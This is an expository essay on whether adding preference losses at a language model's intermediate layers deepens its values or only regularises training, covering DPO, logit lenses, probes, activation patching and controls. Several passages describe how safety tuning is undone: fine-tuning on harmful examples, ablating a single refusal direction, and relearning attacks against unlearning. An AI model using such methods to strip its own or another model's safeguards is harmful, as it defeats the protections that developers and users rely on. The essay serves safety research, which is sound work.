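# Does training a model's intermediate layers on preferences deepen its values, or only regularise the training?

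## Layers, preference training and losses inside a network

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen. Developers normally train it by measuring the error in the top layer's predictions, called the *loss*, and adjusting every layer to reduce it. Preference training, which helps turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, usually works the same way, with a loss that depends on which of two answers people preferred. *Deep supervision*, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, adds losses at intermediate layers.

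A preference loss added to intermediate layers might lead earlier layers to encode the preference and later layers to build on it, which would be one reasonable sense of "deeper" values. Or it might act only as *regularisation*, a constraint that improves results on new data without being the goal of the training. The difference matters mostly for safety, because much ordinary safety tuning seems to act on the first few words of an answer, and a little further training often removes it.

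### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, an account of a browser tool for inspecting models, mention that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. Every layer then computes another vector of the same length and adds it to the one it received. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ the computation inside that layer, then

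$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

The running total is called the *residual stream*. The standard form of this description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). $F_\ell$ consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never from later ones), and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the last vector $h_L$ is the starting vector plus the sum of the layers' contributions.

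Words come back in at the very end. The *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the final vector by it, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation, yields one score per token (a *logit*), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_L)\,W_U\big).$$

To write a whole answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

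Because $h_\ell$ has the same length at every layer, one can replace $h_L$ in this formula with an intermediate vector, a technique called the *logit lens*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that this amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. On GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the resulting predictions move more or less steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, treat the probabilities at an intermediate layer as a *policy*, a rule for choosing tokens that one can train in its own right. To compute an *intermediate preference loss*, the experimenter likewise uses a middle layer's word probabilities as if the network ended there.

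But an ordinary network continues past its middle layers, and nothing in its training requires their vectors to give sensible predictions when multiplied by $W_U$. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the vector at layer 2 may hold low-level information about word positions in directions that $W_U$ ignores, in which case the lens returns gibberish. In *AdaDecode*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the final output matrix to layers 8, 16 and 24 of a 32-layer Llama model and got mostly low probabilities for the tokens that the model went on to produce. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often the input token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

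To say how far off such a reading is, one needs a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The usual one is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to things that are common under $P$. It is not symmetric. If $P$ is a fair coin and $Q$ a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.74 bits in one direction and 0.53 in the other. Belrose and colleagues averaged the predictions of GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared the logit lens with the true output. The divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models that differ about 75-fold in size, were 0.0068 bits apart.

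A small correction fixes most of this. The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer, and applies the logit lens to $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. These are trained, with the model frozen, to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. Wei and colleagues fitted lightweight output heads in much the same way, and many tokens then had high probabilities at the middle layers too. Since neither group altered the model, the information must already have been in the vectors, in a format that does not match $W_U$.

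An intermediate preference loss can fall because training rewrites a layer's vectors into the format of the output, without the layer holding any more information about which answer is better. Comparing logit-lens readings from before and after training cannot distinguish this change of format from a gain in information. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to change the format little. Belrose and colleagues took a tuned lens fitted to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference from a lens fitted to Vicuna itself. But a loss at a middle layer acts directly on the format, so the format may not be as stable under that kind of training.

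### From human comparisons to a loss

After *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They collect good answers to sample prompts and train the model to give each token of those answers a higher probability. Someone has to write those answers. Judging answers is easier, and a person who could not write the ideal answer can often say which of two is better.

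*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such judgements in two further steps. First the developers train a *reward model*, a network that gives a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ for a prompt $x$. They fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Then they have the language model write answers and train it to maximise the score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a frozen *reference model*, typically the SFT model. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are accurate.

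Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the separate reward model. For any reward, the best policy under the KL penalty has a known form: the reference probability of each answer times $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The constant is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

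$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\mu)\big],\qquad \mu=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one ("winner" and "loser"). The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives the whole answer $y$ a probability of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the frozen reference model gives it $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The developer chooses the positive number $\beta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data set. The difference $\mu$ is the *preference margin*, which measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference does. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat the standard RLHF method at controlling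 the sentiment of text, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

An example shows what the loss does and does not control. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04, and $\beta$ is 1. (Real answers have many tokens and so far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) Training starts from the reference model, so the margin starts at zero and the loss at $\log 2$, about 0.693.

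| Probability of preferred answer | Probability of rejected answer | Preference margin | Loss | Weight of the example in the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (start) | 0.04 (start) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.40 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.099 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 0.015 | 0.01 | 1.099 | 0.288 | 0.25 |

When the preferred answer has probability 0.03 and the rejected answer 0.04, the margin is already positive even though the rejected answer is still more likely, because the margin measures change from the reference. The loss is the same at 0.015 against 0.01 as at 0.03 against 0.02, although at 0.015 the preferred answer is less likely than it was at the start. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. The weights in the last column come from the slope of the loss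 and are largest for pairs that the model still ranks badly relative to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model's text degenerate. With a smaller $\beta$, the loss falls more slowly as the margin grows, so training keeps widening the margin for longer. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.099 only brings the loss down to 0.640.

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a large margin can come from one or two tokens near the beginning while the rest of the answer contributes almost nothing. This matters a good deal for safety tuning.

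The margin does not measure values in any rich sense. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, stresses that a reward is a modelling device, distinct from human values, and that it comes from a finite set of comparisons. Researchers who ask about a model's "values" in this setting are asking about the dispositions it acquires from training on such comparisons.

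### How a loss reaches the weights

*Backpropagation* is the procedure that works out how each weight in the network should change. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the loss, layer by layer, and gives for every weight a *gradient*, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradients travel only through the computations that produced the loss. A loss at the output therefore reaches all the layers, while a loss at layer 10 of 32 reaches layers 1 to 10 and has no direct effect on layers 11 to 32. If the experimenter trains on a weighted sum,

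$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{output}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{10},$$

the lower ten layers receive both gradients and the upper twenty-two only the one from the output. So nothing in the added loss obliges the upper layers to use whatever preference information it has produced lower down.

If the loss at layer 10 passes through the model's own unembedding matrix, $W_U$, and $W_U$ is trainable, the added loss also changes the final predictions directly, because the final layer uses the same matrix. Experimenters can avoid this by freezing $W_U$ or by giving layer 10 an *auxiliary head*, a small output module of its own that they usually discard after training.

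Updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments train *low-rank adapters* instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds to it a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so that training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a *rank* (the width of the thin matrices) of 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Gradients still pass through the frozen matrices to adapters in earlier layers. On GPT-3, the method cut trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three.

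Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction data sets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1, provided they are applied to the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices. They fall behind when the data exceed their capacity. Even when the two methods perform equally well, they may change the network differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) compared the weight matrices the two methods produce and found very different structure in them. A result from adapters about where in the network preference training acts may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning.

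### Probes and activation patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's vectors to find out what information they contain. For example, they might collect the vectors at layer 12 for a thousand harmful and a thousand harmless prompts, fit a linear classifier, and test it on new prompts. High accuracy means that the information is present at layer 12, but, as Zhao points out, the model may not use it, because a probe can rely on a correlate that plays no part in the model's behaviour.

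*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation by replacing it and checking whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model continues a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and a matching prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". They copy the layer-20 vector at the word "Tower" from the Eiffel run into the same layer of the Colosseum run and let the remaining layers finish. The output changes to "Paris". The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that same vector, so what can be decoded from a layer can differ from its effect on the output. Activations can also be patched between two models of the same shape. For instance, patching from a preference-tuned model into its untuned reference shows which layers carry enough of the tuning to change the answer.

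Researchers usually express the effect as the share of the original gap that the patch closes. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 4 higher than that of "Rome" in the Eiffel run and 4 lower in the Colosseum run. A patch that raises the difference from −4 to +2 has closed 6 of the 8 points, or 75 per cent. Zhao warns against reading too much into such a number. A successful patch does not rule out other causes, and a layer may still matter when patching it fails, because several parts of the network may do the same job. If a preference loss at many layers did spread a preference through the network, patching any one layer might therefore show very little.

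## How a deeper value would differ from a better-regularised one

Whether a preference spread over many layers counts as a deeper value depends on the meaning of "deeper". Researchers use the word, or a similar one, in at least five ways.

### Five meanings of "deeper"

*Layer depth* is how early in the model's layers a preference is present and in use, for example at layer 10 of 32 rather than only near the output. *Token depth* is how far into an answer safety training still changes the model's predictions, for example at the fiftieth token rather than only at the first few. *Spread* is the number of directions in the internal vectors that one has to remove before the behaviour disappears. *Persistence* is how much further training it takes to remove the behaviour, measured in examples or training steps. *Generality* is whether the preference still guides the model in cases unlike its training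 data. It is probably closest to what people mean by deep values in a person, and it is also the hardest of these properties to measure.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. In an experiment from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), training improved token depth much more than persistence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary harmless conversations and 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully in 42 to 57 per cent of cases, and the retrained model in 3 to 5 per cent. After further fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the retrained model gave harmful answers in 55.2 per cent of cases, compared with 88.9 per cent for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

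A distinction found deep in a model's layers may owe little to preference training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts and scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on safety-trained models scored 0.946 to 0.976, and probes on the base versions of those models scored 0.907 to 0.944. A classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained reached about 0.84. Most of the information the probes used was therefore in the network before refusal training.

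A sum of directions is itself a direction, so a preference that uses several directions may still depend on only one. For example, if a later layer computes a refusal score from a vector $h$ as $a\cdot h + b\cdot h$, the score equals $(a+b)\cdot h$, and removing the single direction $a+b$ sets it to zero. A preference is spread out in an interesting sense only if several parts of the network read different directions and any one of them can produce the behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports the opposite for ordinary chat models, in which removing one direction at all layers largely disabled refusal.

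Spreading a behaviour across many features also doesn't guarantee that it survives fine-tuning. Suppose a refusal score of 1 comes from ten features, each active at strength 1 with a weight of 0.1. A fine-tuning step that lowers every weight by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.1, so ten steps remove it. If the whole score came from one feature with a weight of 1, removing it would take a hundred such steps. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how fine-tuning may easily remove a behaviour that is hard to cut out by hand, since the gradient changes all the relevant weights at once.

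Persistence and generality are separate too. A model might keep refusing every request containing the word "bomb" through a great deal of further training, yet still help with poison. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes measuring the two separately by training an open-weight model on human feedback and on a task that rewards only completion, in both orders. Its measurements would include how well the behaviour resists the later training and whether the model still follows a rule in situations outside the training range. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved worse in settings close to those documents. The effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and it did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests.

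### The rival reading

An added loss can help without changing what the model ends up preferring. A loss at layer 10 gives the lower layers a shorter path to a training signal, so training may reach the same solution in fewer steps. It also constrains those layers, which may rule out solutions that fit the training pairs by accident, so that the model ranks new pairs more accurately. This regularisation reading becomes testable if we add that neither the content of the extra loss nor its layer should matter much, so longer training or another constraint of the same strength should work about as well. If the loss instead deepens the preference, the effect should depend on using a preference loss and on applying it at that layer.

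Better results on new data cannot show whether training the intermediate layers deepened a model's values or only regularised the training. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models on simplified text for which they could compute the lowest possible loss. Models with nearly the same loss still differed in how well they transferred to other tasks, and accuracy on those tasks kept rising after the loss had stopped falling. The differences in transfer correlated strongly with *flatness*, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. So if an intermediate loss only steers training towards a flatter solution, the model may still transfer better. A high training score is even weaker evidence of how a model will behave in new cases. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points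 out that policies with the highest reward in training may behave very differently and much less desirably outside it.

The two readings lead to different predictions about a model trained with an intermediate preference loss. Below, "matched runs" are runs with the same final loss and the same distance from the reference model.

| Test | If the loss deepens the preference | If it only regularises |
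|---|---|---|
| Probes on lower layers | They beat the same probes on the base model and on matched runs | They do about as well as on matched runs |
| Activation patching into the reference model | Vectors from lower layers are enough to change the answer | Patches take effect at about the same layers as after ordinary DPO |
| Skipped layers | The preference margin holds up better than general ability | The two hold up or fail together |
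| Removal by fine-tuning | It takes more examples than after an ordinary regulariser of equal strength | It takes about as many |
| New cases | The model follows the value when value and surface features conflict | The model relies on the same cue as after ordinary DPO |

Skipping layers is a weaker test than it looks. If the experimenter trained layer 10 to favour the preferred answer, the output at layer 10 will show that preference whether the training deepened the value or only regularised the network, because the loss rewarded it there. Reading a layer that had no loss of its own, or leaving out a few layers and running the rest, is more informative. Even then, a well-regularised network may work well in general with layers missing, so the table compares the preference margin with other abilities.

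Only patches from the trained model into the reference can clearly favour the deepening reading, and only if they succeed early in the stack. Patches in the other direction are harder to interpret because a preference spread across layers may survive the replacement of any one layer. Lee and colleagues summarise patches into the reference with a transition depth, the shallowest measured layer at which the patched model recovers at least half of the attainable refusal. A preference loss that moved the transition from layer 20 to layer 10 would be good evidence of greater layer depth. It would not be evidence about persistence, since Lee and colleagues also found that models stripped of their refusals still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

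### Controls

The cheapest control is an auxiliary head that learns from a layer without changing it. The experimenter computes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{output}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{10}\big(\mathrm{sg}(h_{10})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", passes on the vector but blocks the gradient. The head improves while the layers learn only from the output loss. If this detached head ranks answers as well as a head whose gradients do reach the layers, the information was there already and the intermediate loss added none. The comparison also removes the problem of format, since each head can learn whatever format its layer happens to use.

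Moving the extra loss from layer 10 to layer 31 of 32 tests whether its position matters. A loss at layer 31 is so close to the output that it sends the lower layers nearly the same gradient as the output loss, and mainly increases the total weight on the preference. If it helps as much as a loss at layer 10, we have little reason to credit the intermediate position for the benefit. Some of the direct experiments with intermediate DPO include this kind of comparison.

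Runs should also match in how far training has gone. An extra loss generally makes the total gradient larger, so a run with one may simply have trained further. Suppose two models start with preference margins of 1.099 and 0.405, and each step of later fine-tuning lowers the margin by 0.1. The first loses its preference after eleven steps and the second after five, although they differ only in the size of the margin. Matching the runs on final loss deals with this. A model that has moved further from the reference model may also have further to come back, so the runs should match on that distance too, measured by KL divergence on the same prompts. One stopping point will not usually match both, so the experimenter may also need to vary $\beta$ and compare whole curves.

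The size of a training update can explain more than one would expect. Lee and colleagues tested a repair that projects a harmful fine-tuning update onto directions associated with safety training. Against attackers who adapted to the repair, shrinking the update by the same amount worked just as well.

That leaves an ordinary regulariser of equal strength. "Equal strength" can mean that one tunes the regulariser until its run ranks held-out pairs as accurately as the run with the intermediate loss. One then asks whether the two still differ in persistence or on new cases. Weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step) is the obvious candidate, but *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is a tougher one. It trains the model to do well even after the worst small change to its weights:

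$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \ell(\theta+\delta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\delta$ the change and $\rho$ its maximum size. Nothing in this formula refers to values, layers or preferences.

SAM can nevertheless make the effects of training more persistent. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied *unlearning*, or training a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Their baseline used a loss derived from DPO that treats the unwanted material as rejected answers, with no preferred answers. They then retrained the model on a few samples of that material and measured how much unlearning remained by the share of biosecurity questions the model still got wrong.

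| Method | After unlearning | 20 samples, one pass | 20 samples, three passes | 60 samples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| With weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| With gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Weight averaging means averaging the weights from several points in training, and a gradient penalty discourages steep slopes in the loss. All of these are general-purpose smoothing methods, and all slowed relearning. SAM slightly reduced general ability, with accuracy on a broad knowledge test falling from 0.44 to 0.42. It also changed the model's predictions at the first few tokens of an answer, where plain unlearning changed them very little. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies the same idea to models that handle images as well as text.

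These results concern removed knowledge, and a preference might behave differently. But they mean that a developer who wants safety training to survive later fine-tuning has reason to use an intermediate loss that achieves this, even if it only regularises the training. They also mean that higher persistence alone isn't enough to show that a value is deeper, because a good regulariser could produce it too. The advantage of SAM shrank from 0.13 after retraining on 20 samples to 0.08 after 60, so an experiment should report persistence after several amounts of retraining, not just one.

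### Refusing and valuing

Most experiments on safety tuning count refusals because they are easy to count. But a model can refuse a request without judging it harmful, or judge it harmful without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal are represented at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal vectors grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

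To test for cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so it had to give an agreeable-sounding reply if it judged the request harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction to the model's vectors changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction makes models refuse harmless requests. The internal signal of harmfulness also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that reversed refusals. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that tries to link the two directions.

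Dispositions can also change while refusal of harmful requests stays high. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained on the reactions of a person with a particular belief about themselves, such as being worthless. The training used only conversations with a counsellor, but the resulting shift persisted in other roles at 44 to 88 per cent of its original size. Models trained on worthlessness also stated a need of their own less often. Models in every condition still refused 94 to 100 per cent of harmful requests.

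Counting refusals can also mislead because a model can answer safely without refusing. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts for explicit refusal and, with a separate classifier, for safety. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92 per cent of these the model gave a safe answer without any recognisable refusal. An intermediate preference loss that made a model more likely to redirect a user than to say "I cannot" would therefore look like a failure if only refusals were counted.

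Even when researchers measure preferences over a wide range of answers, the training pairs may not determine the value behind them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes this point about single annotations, which may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects what a model learns. In its toy example, two models were first trained on different documents about the values they were supposed to have. One set of documents explained a taste for certain cheeses by a concern for affordability, and the other by pro-American values. Both models then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences, and each generalised according to the value in its own documents.

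An intermediate preference loss normally uses the same pairs as the output loss, so it adds no new information about *why* people preferred one answer. This is a difficulty for the view that it deepens the model's values. The loss could still affect which reason the model picks up, for instance if lower layers represent some features more readily than others. But those features might just as well be formality or length as the morally relevant ones.

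### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a model learns a value or a surface feature from a user's choices. Each trial shows the model a series of one user's choices between two AI tools, in which the preferred tool always combines a certain value with a certain surface feature. For example, the user might consistently choose tools that avoid harm and use formal language over tools that promote justice and use informal language. Either "prefers avoiding harm" or "prefers formality" would explain every choice. The test question then swaps the features, and the model predicts whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm and uses informal language or one that promotes justice and uses formal language. The model's *Deep Value Generalization Rate* is the share of its predictions that follow the value, and random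 guessing would score 0.5.

They used six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as fidelity and justice, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and universalism. They had a language model suggest surface features and kept twenty that human raters found shallow, neutral and widely applicable. The full set has 400 combinations over eight areas such as healthcare and finance, with up to 40 example choices before each test question. To check the wording, they asked people to match options with the values and features each was meant to express, and 98 per cent of the answers were right. In another check, people who knew a user's values predicted the intended choice 91 per cent of the time. That figure isn't a human baseline for the models, which have to infer the value from the examples.

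The average rate across nine models was 0.30. Every model scored below 0.5, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the models were systematically following the surface feature rather than guessing. Giving them more examples made almost no difference. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in three of five pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, apparently because their reasoning often focused on surface features. Explicitly telling them to generalise the underlying value raised the average only from 0.30 to 0.33. The results varied by value, with tradition at 0.51 and universalism at 0.42.

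The nine models are old, and the test is deliberately extreme. Because both rules fit the data perfectly, the rate at which models choose the surface rule measures a default tendency, not errors of logic. The low score with explicit instructions is more clearly a failure. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models did well when told which values the options expressed, which suggests that they have trouble inferring the value from the choices.

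More importantly, the benchmark puts its examples in the prompt and does not train the model. The same design would work for training, which Ashkinaze and colleagues leave for future work. One could run DPO on pairs in which a value and a surface feature always coincide, once with the usual loss, once with an added loss at a middle layer, and once with SAM, then test all three models on the swapped questions. If the intermediate loss raised the share of value-based choices and the other two runs did not, that would be evidence that it made the value more general. A model that ranked ordinary held-out pairs better but still followed the surface feature would be consistent with regularisation.

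Real training data rarely isolate one value so neatly, and training on one value also affects others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They used DPO to train four base models separately on each of 49 values, with 4,000 preference pairs per value, and tested the results on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. Their score is the share of the remaining gap to 100 per cent that training closes. For example, if a model sided with honesty in 60 per cent of the relevant scenarios before training on kindness and in 80 per cent afterwards, the score is 0.5. When they tried to predict these scores in advance, the similarity between two values' written descriptions gave a rank correlation of only 0.05. The best methods based on the model's internal activations reached 0.45, where the highest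 possible was about 0.89. A value's description is thus a poor guide to what training on it will do, and a test of generality that covers only the trained value and its obvious neighbours could miss much of the effect.

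## What auxiliary losses did in image classifiers

Work on image classifiers in 2014 and 2015 gave rise to two ideas about intermediate losses, that they produce better features in the lower layers and that they only regularise training. Networks were then growing from a handful of layers to twenty or more, and the gradient often nearly disappeared before reaching the first layers. Researchers added losses partway up to give those layers a stronger gradient. The added losses also reduced errors on new images in networks that already fitted their training images almost perfectly, which a stronger gradient does not obviously explain.

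### Deeply-supervised nets

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, attached a simple classifier to every layer between the input and the output of a convolutional network, the standard type for images at the time. They reasoned that if a simple classifier can tell from a layer's features what an image shows, the features are good ones, and later layers will do better with them. Each classifier has its own loss, a "companion objective", and training minimises

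$$\|w_{\mathrm{out}}\|^2+\mathcal{L}(W,w_{\mathrm{out}})+\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\alpha_m\Big[\|w_m\|^2+\ell(W,w_m)-\gamma\Big]_+ .$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights of the network's $M$ layers, $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ for those of the output classifier and $w_m$ for those of the classifier at layer $m$. $\mathcal{L}$ and $\ell$ measure classification errors, and the squared terms discourage large weights. The number $\alpha_m$ sets how much layer $m$ counts. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative values into zero, which makes $\gamma$ a threshold. With $\gamma=0.5$, a layer whose total is 0.8 adds $0.3\,\alpha_m$ to the objective, and a layer at 0.5 or below adds nothing and sends no gradient. Each layer therefore only has to classify reasonably well. (The DPO loss has no such floor. It stays above zero at any finite margin, so an intermediate preference loss keeps pushing on its layer throughout training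 unless the experimenter adds a threshold.)

As an option, the companion losses can also fade out over time, through the update

$$\alpha_m\leftarrow 0.1\,\alpha_m\,(1-t/N),$$

where $t$ is the current epoch, or pass through the data, and $N$ the total number of epochs. Applied once per epoch, this rule cuts the weight at least tenfold each time, so the companion losses would hardly matter after two or three epochs. Lee and colleagues remark that training with or without the decay may not make a big difference. If that is right, the companion losses probably do most of their work very early in training.

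Lee and colleagues claimed that companion losses act as "feature regularization", which lowers the test error but not necessarily the training error, and that they make training converge faster, especially with little data. The regularization claim rests partly on results from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Networks with and without companion losses both reached nearly zero training error there, but the network with them made fewer mistakes on new digits. Lee and colleagues report a gain of 26 per cent with only 500 training digits, although that comparison also changes the type of classifier at the output.

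The closest published comparison for Deeply-Supervised Nets is Network in Network, an earlier model whose main building blocks it reused. The error fell from 10.41 to 9.78 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 35.68 to 34.57 per cent on the 100-class version, CIFAR-100. On MNIST it fell from 0.47 to 0.39 per cent, or eight fewer misread digits in 10,000.

### The convergence argument

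For the claim about speed, Lee and colleagues also offer a proof. They split the objective into the output part $P$ and the companion part $Q$, and assume that both are *strongly convex* near the best weights $W^\star$. A function $F$ is strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola in every direction:

$$F(W')\ \ge\ F(W)+\langle g,\,W'-W\rangle+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W'-W\|^2,$$

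where $g$ is the gradient at $W$ and $\lambda>0$ the minimum curvature. If $P$ has curvature $\lambda_1$, $Q$ has curvature $\lambda_2$ and both have their minimum at $W^\star$, then their sum has curvature $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$. Gradient descent gets closer to the bottom of a steeper bowl in the same number of steps. According to their theorem, the companion losses reduce the expected squared distance from $W^\star$ by a factor of the order of $1+\lambda_2^2/\lambda_1^2$. If $Q$ curved three times as strongly as $P$, that would be roughly tenfold.

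The analysis is loose, as they acknowledge. It also assumes a large flat area around the optimum where all solutions do about equally well, but a strongly convex function has no flat areas. In a network with the usual ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the predictions exactly the same, so the output error cannot be strongly convex along that direction. The proof also compares two upper bounds on the distance, but the ratio of the actual distances could be quite different.

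More importantly, the calculation doesn't depend on the companion losses being at hidden layers. Any added term with enough curvature and the same minimum would give the same speed-up. So even if its assumptions hold, the theorem describes better-conditioned optimisation and doesn't show that the lower layers learn anything different.

The shared minimum is also an assumption, supported by Lemma 1. If the classifier at layer 5 meets the threshold $\gamma$, later layers can meet it too, since each could copy its input and reuse layer 5's classifier. This is true if the layers have matching sizes, but it only shows that such weights exist. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) gives a reason to doubt that training would find them. Its plain 34-layer network had a higher validation error than its 18-layer one, although the deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower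 one by copying in its extra layers. *Analysis on Gradient Propagation in Batch Normalized Residual Networks* (2018) notes that adding layers often raises the training error too, which rules out overfitting as the cause.

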